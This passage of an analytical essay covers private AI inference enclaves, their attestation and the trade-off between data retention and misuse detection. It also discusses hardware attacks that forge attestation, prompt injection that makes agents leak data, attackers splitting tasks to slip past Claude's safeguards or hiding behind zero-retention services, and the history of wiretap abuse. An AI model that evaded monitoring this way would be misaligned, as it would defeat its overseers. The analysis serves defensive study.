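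A companion product, Private Safety Processing, runs the safety checks and sends OpenAI only a safety signal. Its classifier needs readable text, so it must also run inside an attested environment for the two products to work together. Outsiders can't yet confirm that it does. When the test began, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design or the names of the test customers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. For now, "verifiable" may therefore mean verifiable only by a few customers. If OpenAI's exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse extends to Private Inference, the enclave needs a way to release content, and customers will want to know exactly what triggers the release.

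### The cost in speed

The graphics processor does its arithmetic on unencrypted data at full speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data sent between it and the main processor. Language models suit this arrangement because they do a lot of arithmetic to turn a short prompt into a short answer.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark from Phala, a company that sells enclave services, measured the performance loss from confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The loss was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for the largest model and for long texts. Chrapek and colleagues, who do not sell such services, got similar results in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput, and the loss shrank as it processed more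 requests together. On Intel processors without an accelerator, throughput fell by under 10% and delays grew by up to 20%.

The loss can be far greater when the model doesn't fit in the accelerator's memory, because the system then keeps moving weights or intermediate results in and out and has to encrypt them each time. *PipeLLM* (2025) reports that an H100 serving OPT-66B, an older Meta model with 66 billion parameters, lost as much as 88% of its throughput this way. In the paper's tests, predicting which data the accelerator would need next and encrypting them early brought the loss below 20% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters.

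These measurements are a better guide than vendors' round figures. OLLM (2025), a company that resells access to Phala's service, advertises a loss of 0.5% to 5% without naming the chip, model or workload. None of the benchmarks covers a model with more than a trillion parameters spread over many accelerators, where traffic between the chips also needs protection. Still, a bank would hardly notice a 7% slowdown, and even a few times that would be tolerable compared with the 600-fold overhead of Belfort's encrypted chatbot. A shortage of suitable machines may be a bigger constraint. The head of OpenAI's project, quoted by IT之家, said that the company was acquiring confidential-computing capacity to expand the test.

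### Attacks on the hardware

Three groups of results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to how much protection an enclave provides, and all concern the products that most cloud services use.

Researchers led by the Belgian university KU Leuven published the Battering RAM attack in September 2025. For less than $50, they built a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The board behaves normally during startup and passes the built-in checks, then later redirects memory accesses. On Intel's SGX enclaves, the researchers could read and change protected data. On AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, they defeated attestation, so that a tampered machine could pass for an approved one. The attacker needs only one brief period of physical access to the server. The board works only with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

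TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the current generation of memory, a month later. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix spent less than $1,000 on equipment, and they needed both physical access and administrator rights on the machine. By recording the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, they recovered secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers, including the keys that sign attestations. Some of them had done this to Intel's DDR4 machines a few weeks earlier, in an attack called WireTap. Nvidia's accelerators rely on the main processor beside them for part of their assurance, so with a stolen Intel key the researchers could make an AI workload appear protected while it ran with no protection, without breaking the accelerator directly.

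Both attacks exploit a design choice that let chip makers protect more memory. Intel's first enclaves used a tree of counters to detect any replay of old memory contents, but they could protect only around 128 megabytes. Server enclaves now cover hundreds of gigabytes, as AI models require. To reach that size, the makers dropped the counters and adopted a simpler encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An eavesdropper can therefore tell when a value repeats, and can put an old ciphertext back without the processor detecting it. Restoring the counters would close part of this gap, but would make enclaves slower and use more memory.

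Intel and AMD said that the protections they claim for their products do not cover physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said that it had no plans to release a fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia said that physical controls in data centres can reduce the risk.

That answer is reasonable for many customers, such as a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider. It mostly fears other tenants and remote intruders, and guards and locked cages protect against burglars. The answer is poor for private AI, which promises that the operator itself can't read the prompts, because the operator employs the guards. If the AI company rents its machines from a separate cloud company, the two would probably have to cooperate to read the prompts, or a court would have to compel both. If the AI company owns the building, the makers' replies don't support the claim that it can't read them.

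Someone could buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key at home, and then sign false attestations for software running anywhere. A client that accepts every genuine chip of that type would encrypt its prompts for the attacker. OLLM was still describing attestation as proof that a workload ran on genuine enclave hardware seven weeks after TEE.fail appeared. A stricter client could accept only chips on a register of machines in known data centres, but it would then have to trust whoever maintains the register.

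Apple's rule against targeting helps somewhat here, but less for customers who send more requests. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 10,000, and each request goes to one server at random. A person who makes 100 requests has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of exposing at least one. A bank that makes 20,000 requests has an 86% chance of exposing at least one, but it will expose only two on average, which is still far better than exposing them all.

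Other attacks need no physical access. StackWarp, which the German research centre CISPA published in January 2026, required only the control over a server's software that every cloud operator has. It interfered with the execution of AMD-protected virtual machines, and the researchers used it to recover a private key and bypass a login. AMD issued patches because this is the kind of attack it says its product protects against. Customers can insist on patched machines, but against TEE.fail they can only ask for different hardware.

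### Running a service that nobody can look inside

If the hardware stays secure, even the provider's own engineers can't inspect the service, which makes some routine tasks awkward. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

Suppose a member of a bank's security team writes code to test the bank's own defences, and the monitor sends OpenAI an alert for a severe cyber risk. OpenAI suspends the account and the bank appeals, but OpenAI has no conversation to reread. According to OpenAI, the customer can investigate with its own records and choose to share them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details about false alarms.

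Voluntary sharing has two weaknesses. A dishonest customer could hand over an edited conversation. The enclave could prevent this by attaching a commitment to each alert, the same kind of fingerprint that zero-knowledge proofs use, so that OpenAI could check the text against it. The other weakness is harder to fix, because an attacker will refuse to share, a law firm with no right to disclose a client's papers may also refuse, and OpenAI can't tell the two refusals apart. Another, more careful classifier could review the case inside the enclave, which would help with the first classifier's careless mistakes but less with mistakes that both are prone to make.

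Incidents raise a similar difficulty. Engineers usually investigate a failure by looking at whatever seems odd, which they often can't predict, but a server of Apple's type gives them only the fields defined in advance. If an agent carried on working after an order to stop, the provider might learn that it made 400 more tool calls, but not what it was trying to do. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero retention has moved the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it. A large bank has staff who can do that work, but many smaller customers don't.

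Gogia also observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of the past. An enclave that erases its memory after each request therefore needs encrypted storage elsewhere, which gives the storage's operator some power over the monitor. The operator can't read an encrypted file or alter it unnoticed, but can replace it with last week's copy, and the monitor would lose everything recorded since. If the bank holds the history, a thief with administrator rights there could do this. The usual protection is a counter that the operator can't turn back, but it is another component that somebody has to build and trust.

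Updates are probably the hardest of these problems, because every change to the code changes m. A customer could keep real control by approving each new measurement by hand, but the service would stop whenever the customer was slow, and few customers could judge the code anyway. Or the client could accept any version that the provider has signed and entered in a public log, which lets the provider change the program alone, though not in secret. Apple does this and promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it. A harmful version could do damage for weeks before outside researchers could examine it. The log deters Apple from releasing such a version, because it could be exposed later, but it doesn't stop data from leaving before then.

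This problem is worse in an emergency. After a discovery like StackWarp, clients should refuse every server that still runs the old firmware, but this causes an outage until the provider has patched enough machines. Publishing a fix before installing it everywhere also shows attackers where the flaw is.

Safety classifiers need changes more often still, as new attacks appear. If the measurement includes the classifier's weights, each retraining produces a new version for customers to accept. If the enclave loads the weights as data after the measurement, the provider can update them daily, but the attestation covers only the program that loads them. A provider could then swap the attack detector for one that looks for merger plans without changing m. Customers should ask which arrangement they are getting.

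### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that code with a certain fingerprint runs in an enclave on a certain type of chip, provided nobody has stolen the signing key or defeated the isolation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* builds on this, arguing that if nobody can add, remove or alter code in the enclave, the company can enforce limits on what the data are used for. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on what the code does. A program that mistakenly copies prompts into its crash reports will still pass every attestation, because attestation identifies the code without checking its behavior.

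If the provider publishes the source code, outsiders can read it, compile it and compare the result with m. They are likely to catch a crude back door but may well miss a subtle one. Reading a neural network hardly helps at all, because nobody can tell from billions of weights what a model will do. And if the provider keeps the classifier secret so that attackers can't test attacks against it, outsiders have only the file's fingerprint and can't inspect the file itself.

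Agents weaken the promise further, even when none of the code is malicious. An agent that searches the web or calls another company's software has to send data out of the enclave. If a malicious web page causes the agent to put the bank's figures into a search query, the figures leave through a permitted connection, even though the hardware has worked as designed. A chatbot can follow the rule that only the answer and a safety signal leave, but for an agent someone has to decide which other destinations to allow and what may be sent there. An attestation can confirm only that the enclave runs the program that applies those rules.

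An attestation also doesn't show how well the monitor works. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and one that catches 40% both produce valid attestations, and only testing can tell them apart. The fingerprint can link test results to the classifier in use, a benefit that gets less attention than privacy. An independent tester could run planted attacks against a specific version of the classifier, publish its error rates and sign its fingerprint. A customer could then confirm that the version monitoring its account is the one tested, and not a cheaper one that the provider switched to afterward.

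## What detection loses when records are not kept

If a provider deletes each request after answering it, a classifier can only assess each request alone, and some kinds of misuse leave very little evidence in any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

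### How weak signs add up

Suppose one account in 100,000 is hostile, and a hostile account is twice as likely as an innocent one to show a certain warning sign, such as a question about what security tools can detect. By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds by two. The odds start at 1 to 99,999. One sign makes them 2 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.002%, and no sensible provider would suspend anyone over that. After n independent signs,

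odds = 2ⁿ / 99,999.

If the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and each sign doubles them, ten signs bring the probability to about 1% and seventeen bring it to about 57% (odds of 131,072 to 99,999). A provider that keeps no records returns to the starting odds with every request, so if each request shows only one sign, the probability never exceeds 0.002%.

This result depends heavily on the signs being independent. Someone who asks about a software weakness is likely to ask about remote access next, whatever their motive, so the second question adds less evidence than it would on its own. If every sign after the first multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, seventeen signs would give a probability of only 1.3%. If all seventeen had a single cause, together they would be no stronger evidence than one sign.

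Innocent accounts also differ from each other. Suppose ten accounts in every 100,000 belong to professional security testers, whose work produces the same signs as an attacker's, equally often. Then no number of signs can raise the probability that an account belongs to an attacker above 1 in 11 (about 9%), because they can't distinguish the one attacker from the ten testers. A longer archive would help only if it contained other evidence, such as a record that the target had agreed to the test.

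Two signs together are sometimes stronger evidence than the calculation indicates, as when the questions about a software weakness and about remote access concern the same company. The monitor can detect this only if it has stored the company's name.

### What a running score can replace

Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once isn't enough, so effective detection requires storing data to connect events across time and accounts. The first claim follows from the arithmetic above, but the second doesn't quite follow, because the provider could store the result of each analysis and delete the text.

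In base-2 logarithms, the example account's odds start at −16.6, and each sign adds 1. The provider can keep only this number, update it after every request, and then delete the request. If the signs are independent and were specified beforehand, the provider will get the same result as an analyst who kept every request and searched them for the same signs. After seventeen signs, both would put the probability at 57%.

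A real score would also have to fall whenever a request shows no sign. If the sign appears in 2% of a hostile account's requests and 1% of an innocent one's, each request without it lowers the score by about 0.015. A hostile account's score then rises by an average of only 0.0056 per request, so it takes roughly 2,900 requests to reach even odds. An automated agent might make that many in a day, but a person typing questions could take months, and the provider would have to keep the score throughout, even though it kept no text.

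Anthropic already does something close to this. Under its zero-retention agreements, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. It doesn't disclose how detailed those results are or whether it adds them up over time. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction individually.

Keeping fingerprints of prompts is a middle option between keeping only a score and keeping a full transcript. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a diagnostic feature, unrelated to safety, that briefly keeps cryptographic hashes of a prompt to compare it with the next one. The company counts this feature as compatible with zero retention. A monitor could use hashes to notice an attacker who sends the same prompt from fifty accounts, but it would miss one who changes a letter each time, because the hash then changes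 completely. Other kinds of fingerprint match near-copies, but they reveal more of the content, because whoever holds them can test guesses about what a customer wrote.

Investigators cannot use scores or fingerprints to answer a new question once the underlying data have been deleted. If they learn in September that a certain style of prompt belongs to a criminal group, they cannot look for it in scores from August, which did not measure it. Anthropic describes a search of the kind that needs records, in which its investigators reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, some with notable potential for misuse in biology. Most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science, so such a search also exposes a lot of innocent work.

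A score also preserves the mistakes that went into it. Suppose the provider later discovers that its warning sign is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a hostile account as from an innocent one, rather than twice as likely. The probability that an account with seventeen signs is hostile is then 0.02%, not 57%. A provider that had kept a count of the signs could recalculate the probability, but without the text of the requests, nobody could check whether the classifier had flagged each one correctly. An appeal against a suspension has the same problem unless the customer has kept the text.

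Finally, the provider has to decide whose score each sign should count toward. An attacker who spreads seventeen signs over seventeen accounts leaves each account at 0.002%. One man in Bangladesh, who used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to generate political stories in fixed batches, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A provider might connect such accounts through payment details or network addresses without keeping any prompts. If the attacker has disguised those, similarities in the text may be the only way to connect the accounts.

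### Finding patterns nobody specified

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to look for unexpected patterns in conversations without having staff read them. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that are close together, and Claude writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts, and another automated check removes descriptions that still seem to reveal private information. Analysts see what remains, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

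In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The team's privacy audit found fewer private details after each stage. Both results are encouraging, but real conversations are messier than artificial ones. The audit also relied on a language model to judge what counts as private, and it offers no mathematical guarantee.

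Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam from similar prompts, although no single conversation looked like a violation. A running score would miss this sort of pattern unless someone had anticipated it. To ban the accounts, staff had to identify the individual accounts in the group, which the privacy measures prevent an ordinary analyst from doing.

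The minimum group size causes a more basic problem for security. It ensures that no description covers only one person, which protects a lone attacker as well as someone with an unusual illness. Clio also reduces how much people read, but it needs readable conversations from many users at once, so someone must still keep the text until the analysis has run.

Later work has gone in two directions. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, uses differential privacy, adding noise to protect both the grouping and the choice of keywords. A language model then writes each description from the keywords without seeing the conversations. This provides the guarantee that Clio lacks, but loses rare topics. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) took a simpler approach, in which classifiers labelled messages and the researchers worked from the labels. Labels can show how many people use a chatbot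 for writing or homework, but, like a running score, they cover only what someone chose in advance to measure.

### Why an alert needs a second look

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 accounts are hostile, the same proportion as before. A monitor that catches 90% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are hostile. If the monitor makes a fresh decision every day and its daily errors are independent, it will flag nearly 30,000 innocent accounts at least once within a month.

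A second check with the same error rates as the first, and unrelated mistakes, would flag about 8 of the 9 hostile accounts and only 1 of the 1,000 innocent ones. It needs new information to examine, because rereading the same score would reproduce the same thousand mistakes. A second classifier reading the same text would probably share some of the first one's errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. Even so, making a second check possible may be the strongest practical argument for keeping content, and it applies to foreseen attacks as well as new ones.

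Someone has to keep the content, but it doesn't have to be the provider. When Anthropic's business customers hold their own records, alerts contain no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer's security team can look up the conversations itself. This works well when a thief has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to find the thief, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker.

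### What providers' threat reports document

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed public evidence of what a provider can find. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic chose the cases for being notable rather than typical.

Several cases support looking across requests. An Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages used 16 separate organisations with free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently once the developer split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. A group in northern Yemen that was designing guided rockets split up its programming in the same way so that no single session would reveal the purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. These requests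 looked ordinary until somebody noticed that the goods were going to Russian defence customers through third countries.

The best-known case is an espionage operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese-speaking operators probably living in Changsha. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and instructions so that each session could continue from the last. The operators took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. One of their automated research programs found more than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in network equipment in one month.

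Pogorelec cites this operation as an attack that spans several interactions, but it is weaker evidence for retention than it may seem. If the agents reloaded their saved files at the start of each session, as the description suggests, a single session could have contained both a list of targets and stolen passwords. A classifier given only that session might well have raised an alarm.

Anthropic doesn't say how it first noticed the group, which records its investigators used, or how long the operation had been running. It describes thousands of calls to a decompiler (a tool that turns compiled software back into readable code), so the investigators probably had logs of what the agents did. They may have needed those logs to discover the operation, or only to work out its extent afterwards.

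In an earlier case, it is similarly unclear whether detection depended on stored records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the company detected an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September 2025, then opened an investigation to establish its scope. The company counted about 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Stored records are clearly valuable for that kind of investigation, because they help identify victims, who need to know that someone has broken in.

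Other discoveries began with tips, public evidence or metadata rather than an archive of prompts. Of nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic traced one after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and another after a tip from OpenAI. A third left public signs of coordination when a network of fake news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. Anthropic also looks for irregular activity in metadata to find the intermediaries through which rival companies copy Claude's abilities. Even in these cases, stored conversations could help confirm a suspicion and identify the people responsible.

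Only one case shows an attacker deliberately using zero retention. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The block led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and that used a zero-retention service to hide the scientists' content. Much of what Anthropic learned about the platform seems to have come from its developers' own use of Claude through accounts without zero retention. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the operator regained access within days, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of the customers' work it failed to see.

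Keeping records doesn't stop fast attacks either. In one intrusion, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that connects events over several weeks would be too late for that victim, but it could have protected later ones, since the same circle of attackers used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. A separate activist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed its requests with those of the legitimate owners. A running score for such an account would combine the thief's behaviour with the owner's, but an investigator with stored conversations might be able to separate the two.

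The September cases also can't show what Anthropic gained from the 30-day rule in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule covers only Anthropic's strongest models, and all the misuse in the report, apart from one campaign to copy Claude's abilities, involved other models.

No provider has published the data needed to compare detection with and without retained records. Threat reports list the misuse that providers caught, and a provider that has deleted its records can't count what it missed. In a statement with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list better monitoring of groups of AI agents as a research priority, so that defenders can detect coordinated misuse and shut it down. They evidently consider the problem unsolved, even for providers that keep all their records.

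Providers could measure the difference by planting simulated attacks in a sample of stored traffic and running their detectors over it three times, first on each request alone, then with running scores, and finally with the full text of the past 30 days. They could then compare the share of attacks each method caught at the same false alarm rate, and how long each method took. Planted attacks would be better than past cases, because investigators found many of the past cases with the help of the records being evaluated.

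## Cases in which access built for monitoring was used by others

Stored conversations are useful to investigators and to anyone else who gains access to them. Telephone companies faced this problem well before AI companies did, because governments have long required them to let the police listen to suspects' calls. Governments have also asked the makers of encrypted products for exceptional access, a built-in way for an authorised third party to read protected data. In its oldest form, key escrow, someone other than the users keeps a copy of the decryption key.

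### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls well enough to defeat any wiretap of the time. The US government persuaded the company to switch to a chip called Clipper, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed so that police could decrypt the calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how the chip worked.

Each chip had a secret key, and two agencies each held a share of it. Before an encrypted call could begin, the two chips exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole block with another key, common to all the chips. An agent with a warrant would decrypt the block, take the serial number to the two agencies, combine their shares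 to get the chip's key, and use it to recover the key for the call.

To stop people from using the cipher without the police access, a chip refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid block. But it didn't know the other chip's secret key, so it couldn't tell whether the call key inside the block was genuine. It could only test the checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, experimented with a card that the NSA had supplied and found that a random block passes this test once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. A user could therefore try random blocks on a chip until one passed. The chance of success after n attempts is

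1 − (1 − 2⁻¹⁶)ⁿ,

which reaches 63% after 65,536 attempts and 95% after about 196,000. The user then had the full strength of the cipher, and the police had a block that decrypted to nonsense.

This flaw let people under surveillance evade wiretaps, while honest users remained open to them. It did not expose anyone's calls. In its reply, NIST (1994) maintained that the design had met its basic objective and noted that the scheme was voluntary. Voluntary use is a weak defence, since a criminal could buy a different product.

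A longer checksum would have fixed the flaw, since forging a 64-bit one would have taken a user around 18 billion billion attempts. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because a growing database of everybody's keys would have attracted spies, and because the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it nearly free. AT&T was the only company to build a full product on the system, and the government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade.

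### The Greek wiretaps

For about seven months in 2004 and 2005, someone tapped around 100 mobile phones belonging to the Greek prime minister, several ministers, senior military officers, activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

The phones belonged to customers of Vodafone Greece, which used exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. These exchanges had a function that could copy a call and send the copy to the police. Ericsson also sold a separate program that staff used to enter each warrant and that kept a log of the taps. A routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying function, but Vodafone hadn't bought the separate program, so calls could be tapped without the software that recorded who was tapping them.

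In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code on three exchanges, altering 29 of about 1,760 program modules while the exchanges kept running. Their code sent a copy of each tapped call to one of 14 "shadow" phones. It stored the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the memory and left itself out of the list of running programs. If an operator typed certain harmless commands followed by six spaces, the exchange stopped logging and disabled the alarm that should have reported that logging had stopped.

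The intruders accidentally exposed the operation on 24 January 2005, when an update they made stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson's engineers looked for the fault and found the list of numbers. Vodafone's chief executive ordered the code removed on 8 March, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace the shadow phones. In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former US embassy official.

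Deleted records hampered the investigation. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days because billing data needed the disk space. An upgrade in July 2005 wiped access logs, and Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books on schedule after six months. Investigators got most of what they learned from snapshots of the exchanges' memory, which the system saved so that engineers could recover from a crash. They used the snapshots to work out whose phones the intruders had tapped, and when. This illustrates the argument for keeping records even when their later uses can't be predicted.

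According to Spinellis, Blaze saw the case as evidence that interception functions invite abuse. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure. Buying the missing program would probably not have helped Vodafone find the taps. An auditor could have compared the program's list of warrants with the exchange's official list of taps, but the intruders kept theirs off that list. A better defence, which Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend, is a separate monitoring computer with its own software, which an intruder in the exchange can't alter.

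### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required US carriers to design their networks so that police with a court order can intercept communications. In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese state-backed hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had reached the systems that handle these orders. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court orders.

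That last item may be the most useful to a foreign intelligence service, because it can reveal which of the service's agents the FBI is watching. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, but only the wiretap systems would hold that information in one place.

It is less clear whether the wiretap systems let the hackers in. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, wrote that the attack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA had forced carriers to build. But a senior FBI official said that the wiretap systems were one target among several and not necessarily the first point of entry (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say*, 2024). At two of the victims, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system. In those two cases, at least, the hackers did not get in through the wiretap system, although it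 gave them more to steal.

The fullest official account since then is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 12 other countries co-signed. It dates the activity, which partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, to at least 2021. The hackers had considerable success using publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and the agencies had not seen them use any previously unknown flaw. But the agencies say they still lack critical information about how the hackers got in.

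The advisory also describes the hackers misusing monitoring tools unrelated to police wiretaps. Many routers can copy passing traffic so that engineers can diagnose faults. The hackers turned on this function to look for administrators' passwords. They also erased or disabled logs, and sometimes broke into mail servers to see whether anyone had noticed them. A company that removed its wiretap system would still have these monitoring functions, because engineers can't run a large network without them.

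Nobody has publicly established how long the hackers were inside the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026) reports that an FBI official said in February 2026 that China would presumably keep the stolen data "in perpetuity". At the time, it was still unconfirmed whether the carriers had fully removed the intruders.

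Systems that store monitoring data can also be breached. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating a breach of a system that stores records of whom its surveillance targets call. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) that the intruders got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, but it could not confirm reports of a Chinese link. The system held no recordings of calls. Similarly, if an AI provider receives only safety signals and no prompts, a thief who stole its list of alerts would still learn which customers it suspects and of what.

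### Is safe access impossible, or just badly built?

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) sets out the classic case against exceptional access. Fifteen security researchers wrote it, including Blaze and Bellovin.

One objection to giving police access to encrypted messages is that it would undermine forward secrecy. A modern messaging app creates temporary keys and deletes them after use, so that someone who steals a phone's long-term key today still can't read last year's messages. If the police must be able to read old messages, somebody has to keep a key that opens them. A second objection is that access would make the system more complex. Every new function can interact with the others in ways that its designers miss, and this one would have to work in secret, so fewer people could test it. A third is that the keys would be worth stealing, because one theft could expose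 millions of people. A fourth is that a company that gave access to one government would find it hard to refuse others.

Only the objection about forward secrecy comes close to a proof of impossibility, because no system can put old messages beyond everyone's reach and still let the police read them. The other objections are judgements about what engineers and institutions are likely to get wrong.

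Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replied in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018). They argued that critics were treating very different designs as one, and that a design's safety depends on its details. Their example became known as the "ghost" proposal. In many messaging services, the provider tells each phone who belongs to a group chat and whose keys to use. Under a warrant, the provider could silently add a police officer to the chat. The encryption would stay as strong as before, and nobody would have to build a database of keys.

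The ghost proposal, which would add an officer to an encrypted chat as a hidden member, answers much of the criticism in *Keys Under Doormats*. The officer can read only messages sent after joining, so forward secrecy survives, and there is no store of keys to steal. But the app has to hide the officer from its user. The Athens intruders hid their software in a similar way, by altering the commands that would have revealed it. Under the ghost proposal, every phone would come with this kind of concealment officially built in, and anyone who gained control of the provider's membership system could use it.

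The three cases fit Levy and Robinson's view better than the claim that safe access is impossible, because none of the remedies required a scientific advance. Clipper needed a longer checksum, Vodafone needed independent monitoring, and the US carriers needed to install available fixes.

Defenders of exceptional access still have to explain why large companies with strong reasons to protect their networks did not apply these security measures. One reason is that no one made them do so. Crystal Morin, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, pointed out in Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) that CALEA sets no minimum security standards. The US telecoms regulator ruled in January 2025 that the law already required carriers to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November.

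Secrecy was also a problem. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a 2022 report for CISA that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks, which the agency withheld for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose standards and prevent the attacks, but that is hard to know. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report, an old signalling protocol, for early reconnaissance. That official and a second one said that the hackers did not use it to break in.

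Good design also has to work in many places at once. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of reaching any one carrier's wiretap system. With 100 carriers and independent risks, the chance that an intruder reaches at least one system in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If better engineering cut the risk at each carrier to 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 10%. This is a large improvement and matters even though some risk remains, but the chance of at least one breach over ten years would still be 63%.

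Exceptional access may also weaken an end-to-end encrypted service more than it weakens a telephone network. A carrier can already hear ordinary calls, because the encryption on a mobile call covers only the radio link. An intruder who controls the carrier's equipment can therefore listen even without a wiretap function, though with more work. A provider of end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, so giving it a way to read them creates a new danger. Most AI services today are more like telephone carriers, because the provider's computers process the text of each prompt to answer it.

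### Scanning on the user's own device

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known child abuse images. Before an iPhone uploaded a photo to iCloud storage, it would compare a fingerprint of the photo with a list of fingerprints of those images. Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about 30 of them. The plan seemed to avoid the dispute over decryption, because nobody would hold a spare decryption key and the police would not decrypt anything.

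Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) answered in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a paper by many of the same researchers. They argued that scanning a message before encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting it, and that it is in one respect worse than a wiretap, because it examines everybody and not just suspects. It could also reach files that the user never meant to send. Their main concern was that whoever controls the list of fingerprints to search for could change it. If they added the fingerprints of political leaflets, the same software could search for those on a billion phones, and users would see no difference.

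Critics also doubted that scanning would catch determined criminals, who would have a copy of the detector on their own phones and could alter an image until it no longer matched. An attacker could also make harmless images that match, to incriminate someone or overwhelm the reviewers. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from the phone's software and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

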